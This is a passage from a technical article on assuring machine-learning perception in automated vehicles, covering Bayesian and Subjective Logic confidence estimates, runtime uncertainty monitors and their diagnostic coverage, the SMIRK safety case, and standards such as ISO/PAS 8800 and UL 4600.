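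Ignoring the type of failure does not affect the conservative result as long as the monitor has not failed, but it can make a large difference after a single failure. In one scenario, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails at most about once in 10 billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one wrong one. To regain 95% confidence in the same limit, an assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions, while one who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion.

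Recording the type of failure can reduce confidence in a monitor. Suppose the log shows that its one failure was a missed intervention. A sceptic can argue that a good monitor's rare errors would nearly all be needless interventions, so a missed intervention is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The argument does not work if the log records only "one failure", since the error could have been a needless intervention. An assessor who uses the less detailed log therefore gets a more favourable result without having any evidence against the sceptic.

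For logs that lack this detail, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and report the lowest. With two failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives or one of each.

Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that nobody could select the worst prior before seeing the failure, but argue that an assessor could have held it, because it agrees with everything the assessor had stated. Their figure of 10 trillion assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵, which no test could confirm. By their formula, lowering this minimum to 10⁻²⁰ would only about double the figure. But if the assessor can't justify any minimum, no number of correct decisions restores the confidence.

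Both results assume that the decisions are independent. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about this, the guaranteed confidence first rose and then fell towards zero as the number of failure-free decisions grew. A very long run without a failure may only mean that the car stayed in easy conditions.

### Shadow mode as evidence of reliability

Even a detailed log is useful only if someone can establish the correct decision in each case. If a monitor brakes and no collision follows, the recording does not show whether the braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad's model does not account for errors in this reconstruction.

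Shadow mode avoids part of this problem because the model has no control over the car. If the monitor would have braked for an obstacle and the car drove on through empty road, the alarm was false. If the driver braked, engineers again have to work out what would have happened had the driver not braked. Shadow mode also can't show how traffic behind would have reacted to the monitor's braking. It provides a detector's outputs without labels, so somebody still has to find the pedestrians the detector missed.

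### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Once engineers have counted successes and failures, Subjective Logic gives them a way to state the result together with the amount of evidence behind it. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1:

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

Here r is the number of successes, s is the number of failures, and W is a prior weight, usually 2. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the expected success rate as adding one success and one failure. The value u describes how little evidence there is about a rate, not how uncertain a single detection is.

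*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies subjective logic to a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. On test data, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Dividing the detections, the misses and a prior weight of 2 by their total of 2,442 gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

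The uncertainty is this small only because there were 2,440 cones. It would be the same if the detector had missed half of them, or if every image showed the same cone on one sunny afternoon. Engineers can correct for repetition as they do for correlated frames. If the cones came in groups of 40 with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 119 independent ones, and the uncertainty would rise to 0.017, twenty times as high. But engineers cannot use any formula based on these counts to detect that the dataset lacks fallen cones or cones at night.

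Herd, Heinemann and colleagues therefore add further uncertainty by hand, for example to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality. The amount is a matter of judgement, and because the calculated uncertainty is so small, nearly all of the final uncertainty can come from that judgement.

### One estimate for each driving situation

A single success rate also hides differences between driving conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate opinion for each. It combines these into an overall opinion by weighting each situation by how often the vehicle is likely to encounter it.

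The car may be unable to identify its situation with certainty. If it puts the probability of rain at 80%, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. If the detector fails more often in rain, a miss is itself evidence of rain. This rule ignores that evidence, so it makes the estimated failure rates for the two situations too similar. If the car always rated rain and dry weather as equally likely, the two estimates would be the same.

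The first test of CUBICS used simulated counts from eight situations, which combined rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night. The estimates started from no knowledge and came close to the true failure rates after 5,000 simulated cycles, with wider distributions for rare situations. This confirms that the calculation works. However, the test always supplied the correct situation and kept each situation's failure rate constant, so it did not examine the assumptions most likely to fail on the road.

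For the second test, Herd and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K and counted the people it found and missed in the validation images:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

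The pooled detection rate of 65% obscures the poor result in fog, where the rate was 25%. With only 22 people in the fog sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 44%, but even the upper end is far below the pooled rate. Herd and colleagues classify this as a case where detection looks adequate and only more testing is missing, which does not fit a rate of 25%. The fog result still needs some caution, because the 22 people could come from a handful of images, and one dense patch of fog would then account for much of the result.

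The detector did slightly worse on clear days than on average over all images, so it must have done better in some other weather or light. This suggests that weather and time of day leave out much of what makes a person hard to detect, such as distance or a crowd. Herd and colleagues also note that missing a distant, hidden pedestrian counts as much as missing a nearby one in full view.

### Comparison with a pooled rate

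The combined CUBICS estimate for people has the same expected value as the pooled estimate, 0.653, because the weights for the situations came from the same images. The weighting matters when a fleet drives in a different mix of conditions. A fleet that met half of its pedestrians on clear days and half on rainy nights would detect about 62% of them, and engineers could calculate this before the fleet set out.

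The two estimates differ in their uncertainty, which is 0.0017 for CUBICS and 0.00008 for the pooled count. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the CUBICS value was also 15 to 25 times as high. Herd and colleagues regard the pooled estimate as overconfident, and they are right that it ignores differences between situations. But 0.0017 is also very small, and they did not check on separate recordings whether the wider CUBICS distribution contains the true rate more often. The separate rows of the table are more useful to an engineer than the combined figure.

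### Wrong context labels and scarce data

Herd and colleagues also simulated errors in recognising the situation by reassigning up to half of the clear-day results to snowy nights or foggy dawns. The estimates for these conditions became too optimistic, especially in fog, where there were few genuine results to offset the misassigned ones.

Mislabelling only 1% of the clear-day results as fog adds about 28 people found and 15 missed to the fog results. By the formulas above, the expected detection rate in fog then rises from 25% to 51%, and the uncertainty u falls from 0.083 to 0.030. Under Herd and colleagues' own formula, u can only fall as results are added, which contradicts their claims that the uncertainty increases with the share of wrong labels and that the errors do not lead to false precision. A vehicle that occasionally mistakes a clear day for fog would therefore report a better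 detection rate in fog with more confidence.

The choice of prior also matters when data are scarce. Raising the detection rate assumed before seeing any evidence from 10% to 90% moved the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283, but left the one for clear days at 0.65. In the most extreme case, the validation images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A plain count gives a detection rate of 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which at least makes it clear that this situation has barely been tested.

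CUBICS never reduces the weight of old results, which becomes a problem in long use. After a software update, thousands of results from the previous version would outweigh the first few hundred from the new one. Many combinations of conditions would also have almost no results, as with slices of a dataset.

### Updating confidence in a claim during operation

UL 4600 provides for safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI is a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false as it stands. The method of Herd, Heinemann and colleagues uses SPIs to adjust the confidence in a claim while the vehicle drives.

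The method was tested on the cone detector in the simulator CARLA. A frame violates the safety performance indicator (SPI) if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. For every ten frames, the software calculates an opinion on whether the SPI holds. Three violations give a belief of 7/12, or 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The software then updates the opinion on the claim about the detector by adding the new evidence to the old, and then moving part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the violations.

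The second step deliberately departs from Bayesian statistics. Without the uncertainty added by hand, a Bayesian update with seven good frames and three bad ones would lower the cone detector's belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. The second step lowers it to 0.716 if it moves a quarter of the belief, matching the SPI's disbelief of 0.25. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want this larger drop because a violation may mean that conditions have changed and the old tests no longer apply. A Bayesian update that treats the detection rate as constant would need hundreds of bad frames to produce the same result.

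After the update, however, the disbelief can no longer be read as a miss rate. Read that way, its value of 0.28 would mean that the detector had missed more than a quarter of its cones, which the evidence doesn't show. A team can use such a value to trigger an alarm, but not to calculate crash risk. The evidence also mixes units, since the original counts refer to cones and the new ones to frames. A frame in which the detector misses four of ten cones counts as a success and raises confidence in a detector that is supposed to find 96% of cones.

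The method also assumes that successive windows are independent, which is doubtful when a car spends a minute driving past the same roadworks. The simulator supplies the true position of every cone, which a vehicle on the road does not have.

An SPI based on uncertainty would not need the true positions of objects. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues give the number of low-confidence classifications as an example of an early indicator. Another would be the number of tracked objects that change class several times within a few seconds. Such an indicator would have registered a violation before the Tempe crash, and might have done so on earlier runs when people crossed between intersections. But it registers no violation when the detector is consistently wrong, so a team would have to compare it with labelled errors before relying on a low count.

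### What the public record contains

Outsiders can learn little about uncertainty signals in vehicles on the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the agency's completed investigations of crashes with developmental automated driving systems and links to the documents for each. These documents help explain how failures happen, but they can't be used to measure how often a warning signal was right because they leave out trips without a crash. The published timeline for the Tempe crash gives the car's classifications and predicted paths to a tenth of a second but no confidence values, so nobody outside the company can use it to check whether the classifier's scores fell as the class kept changing.

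According to NTSB, federal guidance at the time invited developers to publish a safety self-assessment covering 12 areas, including validation methods and data recording. The uncertainty of the perception software was not one of these areas. Submitting an assessment was voluntary, and NTSB recommended making it mandatory. Arizona required no safety application from companies that tested with an operator on board.

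Salako and Muhammad illustrate their method for field evidence with an invented log, Herd and colleagues use a public set of labelled images, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues use a simulator. Because data are scarce, none of them tests a method on records from an operating fleet.

More detailed field studies are possible. Salako and Muhammad describe the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, an American field trial of warning systems in connected vehicles. It recorded video and took vehicle data ten times a second, and analysts classified the warnings as valid, false or missed. Comparable records for automated vehicles would list each detection's uncertainty estimate, whether the detection was correct, the driving conditions and the software version. An outside assessor could use a random sample of these records to check the calibration of an operator's uncertainty estimates and its rejection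 thresholds separately for rain, darkness and distance.

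## How uncertainty estimates support a safety argument

Even with a good sample of fleet records, an assessor needs to know which claim the records support. In a safety argument, engineers break one claim about the vehicle into smaller claims until they can back each one with evidence. Many draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions.

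### An argument for the pedestrian detector

The top claim might be that the pedestrian detector's errors cause no unreasonable risk when the car drives at up to 50 km/h in town, in dry weather or rain. It rests on assumptions, for example that the camera is clean, that it is mounted as it was for the training recordings, and that a separate argument under ISO 26262 covers hardware faults. The team could divide the claim into five smaller ones:

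| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What an uncertainty estimate can add |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are strict enough | Braking distances, crash analysis | A measure to set limits on, such as a standard deviation of at most 0.5 m for a pedestrian's position |
| The training data cover the operational design domain | Counts by condition, learning curves | A sign of thin coverage, such as high epistemic uncertainty on rainy nights |
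| The detector meets its requirements | Tests on labelled recordings | A qualifier on the result, such as a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate |
| The car copes with the remaining errors | Tests with known errors | A fault detector that flags doubtful outputs while driving |
| The argument itself is sound | Reviews, field data | A degree of confidence in each claim |

The standard deviation describes the uncertainty in one bounding box, the confidence interval describes the uncertainty in a result estimated from a test sample, and the confidence in a claim describes what the engineers know. For example, a detector can mistake a reflection for a real object with a score of 0.99, even in a test that measures its overall error rate very precisely.

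The team should write the safety argument before it collects most of the evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) describes the common alternative, in which engineers finish the design and then assemble an argument from the documents they have. It cites a warning that such arguments are built around whatever evidence is available, a bias that has already contributed to severe incidents in aviation. For example, a team with a good AUROC would be tempted to choose claims that an AUROC can support.

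### Uncertainty as a fault detector

Research papers often say that safety-critical systems need uncertainty estimates without explaining what a safety engineer should do with them. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) criticize this omission in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* and propose treating an uncertainty estimate as a mechanism that detects faults during operation and reacts to them. Safety engineers already build such mechanisms, such as the circuits that check a processor's memory, to handle failures they don't prevent during design.

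Engineers first have to define the faults more precisely than "wrong output". Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest separate types for a missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle, a car mistaken for a pedestrian, and heading errors of different sizes. Each type can then have its own integrity level. The list has to follow from the safety requirements, because some errors are harmless. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar road sign meaning "stop" for another sign with the same meaning, so the car still stops.

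Next, engineers set a threshold. A fault is either present or absent, so all that matters here is whether the uncertainty value is above or below the threshold. Aravantinos and Schlicht see this as a great simplification. Nobody can label the correct uncertainty of an image, but a team can count how many known errors the threshold catches. This is enough for a monitor that only raises a flag, but a planner with a limit on collision probability still needs a realistic spread.

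The share of faults that the monitor catches is its diagnostic coverage, a term from ISO 26262. Engineers also have to specify how the car reacts when the monitor raises a flag. It could slow down, take more measurements or check the radar. If two components disagree, their uncertainties can help decide which one to rely on. Aravantinos and Schlicht leave the choice of reaction to the system's architects, but that choice determines how many false flags are acceptable.

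### What remains when a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 errors

Suppose a team tests the detector on 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the monitor flags 900 of the wrong ones. Its diagnostic coverage is 90%, and 100 errors remain. If e is the error rate and c the coverage, the rate of unflagged errors is

r = e · (1 − c)

which is 1% × 0.1 = 0.1% here. At ten outputs per second, the detector makes 360 errors an hour and the monitor lets 36 of them through. If the requirement allows only one unflagged error in 10,000 outputs, the team needs a coverage of 99%, or a detector that makes a tenth as many errors and a monitor that still catches 90% of them.

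The monitor also flags some correct outputs. If it flags 5% of the 99,000 correct ones, that adds 4,950 false flags to the 900 justified ones. The car then gets a flag every 1.7 seconds, and only 15% of the flags point to an error. The car can't brake hard at every flag, but it might be able to briefly check the flagged output against the radar.

The average of 90% can hide the errors that matter most:

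| Fault type | Errors | Flagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box where nobody is standing | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| Pedestrian classified as something else | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Pedestrian missed entirely | 250 | 0 | 0% |

The first two rows add up to the 1,000 wrong outputs. The third row contains pedestrians for whom the detector produced no box, so a monitor that scores boxes has nothing to flag. Including them lowers the coverage to 900 of 1,250, or 72%. Aravantinos and Schlicht list missed objects among the faults, but detecting them requires something other than a score for each box.

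Like AUROC, coverage can fall when the detector improves. If retraining removes 500 of the 900 errors that the monitor used to flag, coverage drops from 90% to 80%, although the monitor still misses the same 100 errors. A team should therefore report the number of unflagged errors next to the coverage.

If the 1,000 errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the coverage is about 88% to 92%. To show coverage of at least 99% at the same confidence, the team would need 299 independent errors, all of them flagged. If 1% of outputs are errors, the team would have to label about 30,000 independent outputs to find that many.

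### How far the comparison with hardware faults goes

Diagnostic coverage comes from work on random hardware faults, whereas standards treat software errors as systematic. A program given the same input and internal state returns the same result, so engineers who find a mistake are expected to fix it instead of estimating how often it occurs. A neural network is software, so its errors would seem to be systematic too.

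Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that a neural network's errors resemble random ones. If a pedestrian moves slightly in an image, the network may suddenly give a different answer, and nobody can predict which small movements will have this effect. Similarly, two hardware tests that look identical to an engineer differ in the state of countless atoms, and one may fail while the other succeeds. In both cases, engineers use probability to describe what they don't know.

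This justifies measuring an error rate, but a network's errors also recur in similar scenes. Suppose the car makes the same error in ten successive frames as it approaches a pedestrian, and the monitor misses 10% of errors. If the monitor's failures were independent, it would miss all ten errors in one of every 10 billion approaches. If the ten frames are nearly identical, it misses all ten in closer to one approach in ten. Errors also recur across a fleet. A worn-out memory chip affects one car, but a poster that the network mistakes for a pedestrian affects every car with the same software that drives past it.

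The monitor and the detector can also fail together if they were trained on the same data. Suppose the detector's error rate is 1% in familiar conditions and the monitor's coverage is 90%. In fog, which was absent from the training data, the error rate rises to 5% and the coverage drops to 50%. The rate of unflagged errors then rises 25-fold, from 0.1% to 2.5%, although the detector's error rate rises only fivefold. Engineers who combine the error rate from one test with the coverage from another would miss this. They need to measure both in the same conditions and, as with the thresholds that Patel and Jung transferred, check them again when the conditions change.

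An uncertainty flag doesn't show what caused the error. Abrecht and colleagues point out that very different conditions can lead to the same wrong output and require different remedies. If the detector misses a pedestrian because of glare, a second sensor may help. If it misses someone in a wheelchair because its training data included no wheelchair users, it needs new training data.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

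*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component that uses a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is deliberately narrow: a rural road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

If the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An autoencoder then tries to reconstruct the part of the image containing the detected object. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake. A final set of rules discards impossible results, such as flying pedestrians. Rejecting detections protects against needless braking, which is dangerous for following traffic, but SMIRK also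 does not brake for a pedestrian it wrongly rejects.

Borg and colleagues had to try several versions of the autoencoder. One that processed the whole image detected nightfall or heavy fog but barely responded to a strange object, because the background dominated the result. The final version processes the object's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. It still could not separate pedestrians from other objects at close range, so SMIRK uses it only beyond 10 m.

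The unfamiliar objects in the tests were simple geometric shapes. The table gives results within 80 m on images that an independent team used for verification:

| Measure | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| False detections per image (limit 0.1%) | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-frame sequences with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

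The autoencoder removed 93% of the false detections, and without it the system would have failed its requirement. But it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians within 50 m of the car, nine for every false detection it removed. The miss rate within 50 m was still well below the limit of 7%.

The results for sequences are less reassuring. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss. In the results, Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% and count the requirement as met. Under the 1% limit, the detector alone meets the requirement, but the version with the autoencoder does not.

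The rejected pedestrians were also very unevenly distributed among the three simulated people in the verification images. A male construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections, a child for 203 and a woman in business clothes for 13. The training images contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, so the autoencoder most likely flagged the worker's clothing as unlike the training data, as it was designed to do. Even in this clothing, the detector alone missed him in only 0.1% of images, but adding the autoencoder raised this to 3.8%.

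SMIRK is designed to ignore an object in all later frames once it has classified it as unfamiliar, so a single mistaken rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the approach. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in 23, but only four involved the construction worker. It never braked for a geometric shape. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated world has very little variety in non-pedestrian objects, so the 93% does not indicate how SMIRK would treat a plastic bag or a deer.

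Two publicly funded German projects address the harder problem of detecting pedestrians in towns. In KI Absicherung, which ran from 2019 to 2022, car makers, suppliers and research institutes generated synthetic street scenes, tested remedies for particular weaknesses of neural networks and tried to connect the results to a safety argument. Safe AI Engineering, which began in 2025, aims to extend such an argument over the whole life of an AI function. KI Absicherung did not settle which evidence is enough. In 2023, Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* still found no industry consensus on which methods suffice to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical setting.

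### What the standards and guidance require

SMIRK follows AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. According to Borg and colleagues, the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The model has to be tested on verification data that had no influence on its training, so SMIRK's developers left those tests to engineers from another company.

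Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a stop-sign detector. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m, and place it within 1.2 m of its true position. Hawkins combines the requirements for missed signs, false detections and position into one figure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Developers must then justify that reaching this figure guarantees that all three requirements are met, since good performance on one could offset poor performance on another.

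The precision must hold across four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of brightness, obscured signs and damaged signs. One data requirement is to include samples of every viable combination of these levels. There are up to 1,728 combinations, so the example's 52,000 images average about 30 per combination, or less than one per combination for each of the 43 types of sign. The developers fill gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

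In the verification tests, the chosen model meets the precision target only up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins notes that a result like this may lead developers to restrict operation to fog up to a certain level. The car would then have to recognise when the fog exceeds that level. The software in the example can reject images that are too dark or noisy, but it doesn't use an uncertainty estimate for the detector's outputs. The example also doesn't cover deployment.

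*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) derives 19 evidence criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and AMLAS. The next table combines some of these criteria with the requirements described by Hawkins and by Abrecht and colleagues. The uses in the last column follow from the methods discussed so far; none of these sources assigns them.

| Stage | What developers have to provide | Possible use of an uncertainty estimate |
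|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The chain from triggering condition to AI error (ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 6.7 and 13.3); a list of triggering conditions (ISO 21448, clause 7) | Suggests conditions to investigate |
| Requirements | Links to the vehicle's safety requirements; a report of conditions in which the AI system does not meet its own (ISO/PAS 8800) | A measurable limit |
| Data | An analysis of gaps in the dataset and their causes (ISO/PAS 8800, clause 11) | Shows where the model lacks experience |
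| Design | Measures against remaining errors, with an argument that they work (ISO/PAS 8800) | A monitor with measured coverage |
| Verification and validation | Tests with pass and fail criteria (ISO/PAS 8800); an acceptable residual risk from unknown scenarios (ISO 21448, clause 11) | Ranks test cases and qualifies results |
| Operation | Run-time monitoring and updated safety indicators (ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14); field monitoring (ISO 21448, clause 13) | An indicator that needs no labels |

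Priyadershi and colleagues used their criteria to assess methods that explain a network's decisions, checking whether a method's output has the right form before checking whether it is accurate. For example, hazard analysis requires a chain of causes, which even an accurate ranking of influential features doesn't provide. An uncertainty estimate would also fail this test, because it can show that the detector is less reliable on rainy nights but not whether the cause is water on the lens or a lack of training images. However, a number that rises when something is wrong has a suitable form for monitoring during operation.

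A causal model can have the right form and still miss real effects. When Priyadershi and colleagues fitted one to 1,996 disturbed driving clips, it linked only three of seven kinds of disturbance to changes in the car's path. Rain and fog were among the four it left out, although a simpler comparison showed that all seven had an effect. The criteria also depend on how "cause" is interpreted. Priyadershi and colleagues use the strict sense from causal statistics and say that other readings would favour particular methods less.

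Loba and colleagues cite the view that developers can read ISO 26262 as calling for a safety case shortly before release, whereas under UL 4600 they can base the whole development on the safety case. UL 4600 also provides for safety performance indicators during operation.

The law is less specific about uncertainty than the standards. Loba and colleagues state that manufacturers need a safety argument to obtain type approval under international regulation. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles requires authorities to assess a manufacturer's safety concept and audit its safety management. Its rules on virtual testing require manufacturers to characterise the uncertainty of their simulation results. This concerns the simulator's accuracy and would not show whether a detector's 90% confidence can be trusted on the road. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024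 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it prescribes no measure of perception uncertainty. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards.

### Doubts about the argument itself

An argument that met every requirement on such a list would still be unconvincing if its evidence supported its claims poorly. Burton and Herd call this problem assurance uncertainty. In principle, a detector is safe enough if the probability of a correct output, weighted by how often each input occurs on the road, reaches an agreed level. Nobody knows how often each input occurs, so engineers measure the error rate on a finite set of images and count every image equally. Engineers then have to explain in the argument why this error rate is a good substitute for the weighted probability.

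Four levels of uncertainty, taken from the economist Sheila Dow, can be applied to the monitor that flags 900 of 1,000 errors. On the first level, the world varies by chance, so the monitor would not flag exactly 900 errors in another test. On the second, the team is unsure of the true coverage, which it can express as an interval from 88% to 92%. On the third, the evidence may be incomplete, for example because the 1,000 errors include no children in fog. On the fourth, the team may not understand why the monitor works, so it can't tell which new conditions would make the monitor fail. Statistics can handle the first two levels, but the fourth has to be assessed almost entirely by judgement. A narrow interval on the second level therefore does not rule out a mistake on the third or fourth.

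Burton and Herd apply this to a pedestrian detector with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. To define an unfamiliar input, engineers need to know what a familiar one is, which is difficult without a complete description of what counts as a pedestrian. Tests show only how the monitor reacts to the unfamiliar inputs that the testers chose. It is also unclear how much the monitor reduces the overall error rate. If only 5% of the detector's errors occur on unfamiliar inputs, even a monitor that catches every such input leaves the other 95%.

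SMIRK has all three problems, because its unfamiliar objects are cubes and pyramids and its autoencoder treats a construction worker as unfamiliar too. Burton and Herd suggest simplifying the task so that the detector reports every obstacle, human or not, which would make the worker's clothes matter less. They also recommend narrower operating conditions, targeted tests and observation in the field, with developers relaxing restrictions only as the evidence grows.

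### Can confidence in an argument be a number?

Some researchers want to give each claim a numerical confidence and calculate the confidence in the top claim from these values. Burton and Herd list proposals based on Bayesian inference, Dempster–Shafer theory and Baconian probabilities, which count the identified doubts that engineers have resolved. The Subjective Logic methods of Herd and colleagues are another example.

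Numerical estimates of uncertainty help whoever decides whether to release the vehicle, because words like "sufficient" can conceal that two assessors have very different standards. A calculation also shows which claim contributes most to the total doubt, so a team can see where more evidence would help. It can be updated when new failure reports arrive from the fleet, which is hard to do consistently with a long written justification.

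Critics reply that the inputs are often opinions. Burton and Herd note that all these methods need reliable confidence values for the parts of the argument, but that these values are uncertain and subjective. The result also depends on how engineers combine the values. Suppose the five smaller claims for the pedestrian detector each have a confidence of 95%, and the top claim is true only if all five are. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It is 95% if all five claims would fail together, and 75% if no two could fail together. Engineers rarely know which case applies, although the same missing data could easily undermine several claims at once.

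A more serious objection is that the calculation covers only the claims somebody has written down. For example, adding a forgotten claim about people on kick scooters would lower the calculated confidence, even though it would improve the argument.

The main alternative, proposed by Hawkins and colleagues in 2011, is for engineers to write a separate confidence argument for each important step in the safety argument. Each confidence argument gives reasons to believe the step, lists the remaining doubts and explains why they are acceptable, so that a reviewer can question them. However, Burton and Herd point out that this method does not quantify the risk that the top claim is false. They conclude that a robust argument needs both quantitative evidence and qualitative reasoning.

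The critics have the stronger case against using a single figure for the whole argument, but their objections apply to some parts more than others. An interval for diagnostic coverage has a clear meaning if the errors are a representative sample, and another team can check it. A confidence of 0.9 that the list of triggering conditions is complete is an opinion with no corresponding experiment. The team can still vary such a value to see how much the result depends on it. In the earlier conservative Bayesian inference example, lowering the assessor's initial confidence from 90% to 50% roughly quadrupled the required number of failure-free decisions. When a release decision depends that heavily on one judged value, the team needs more evidence for that value before doing further calculations.
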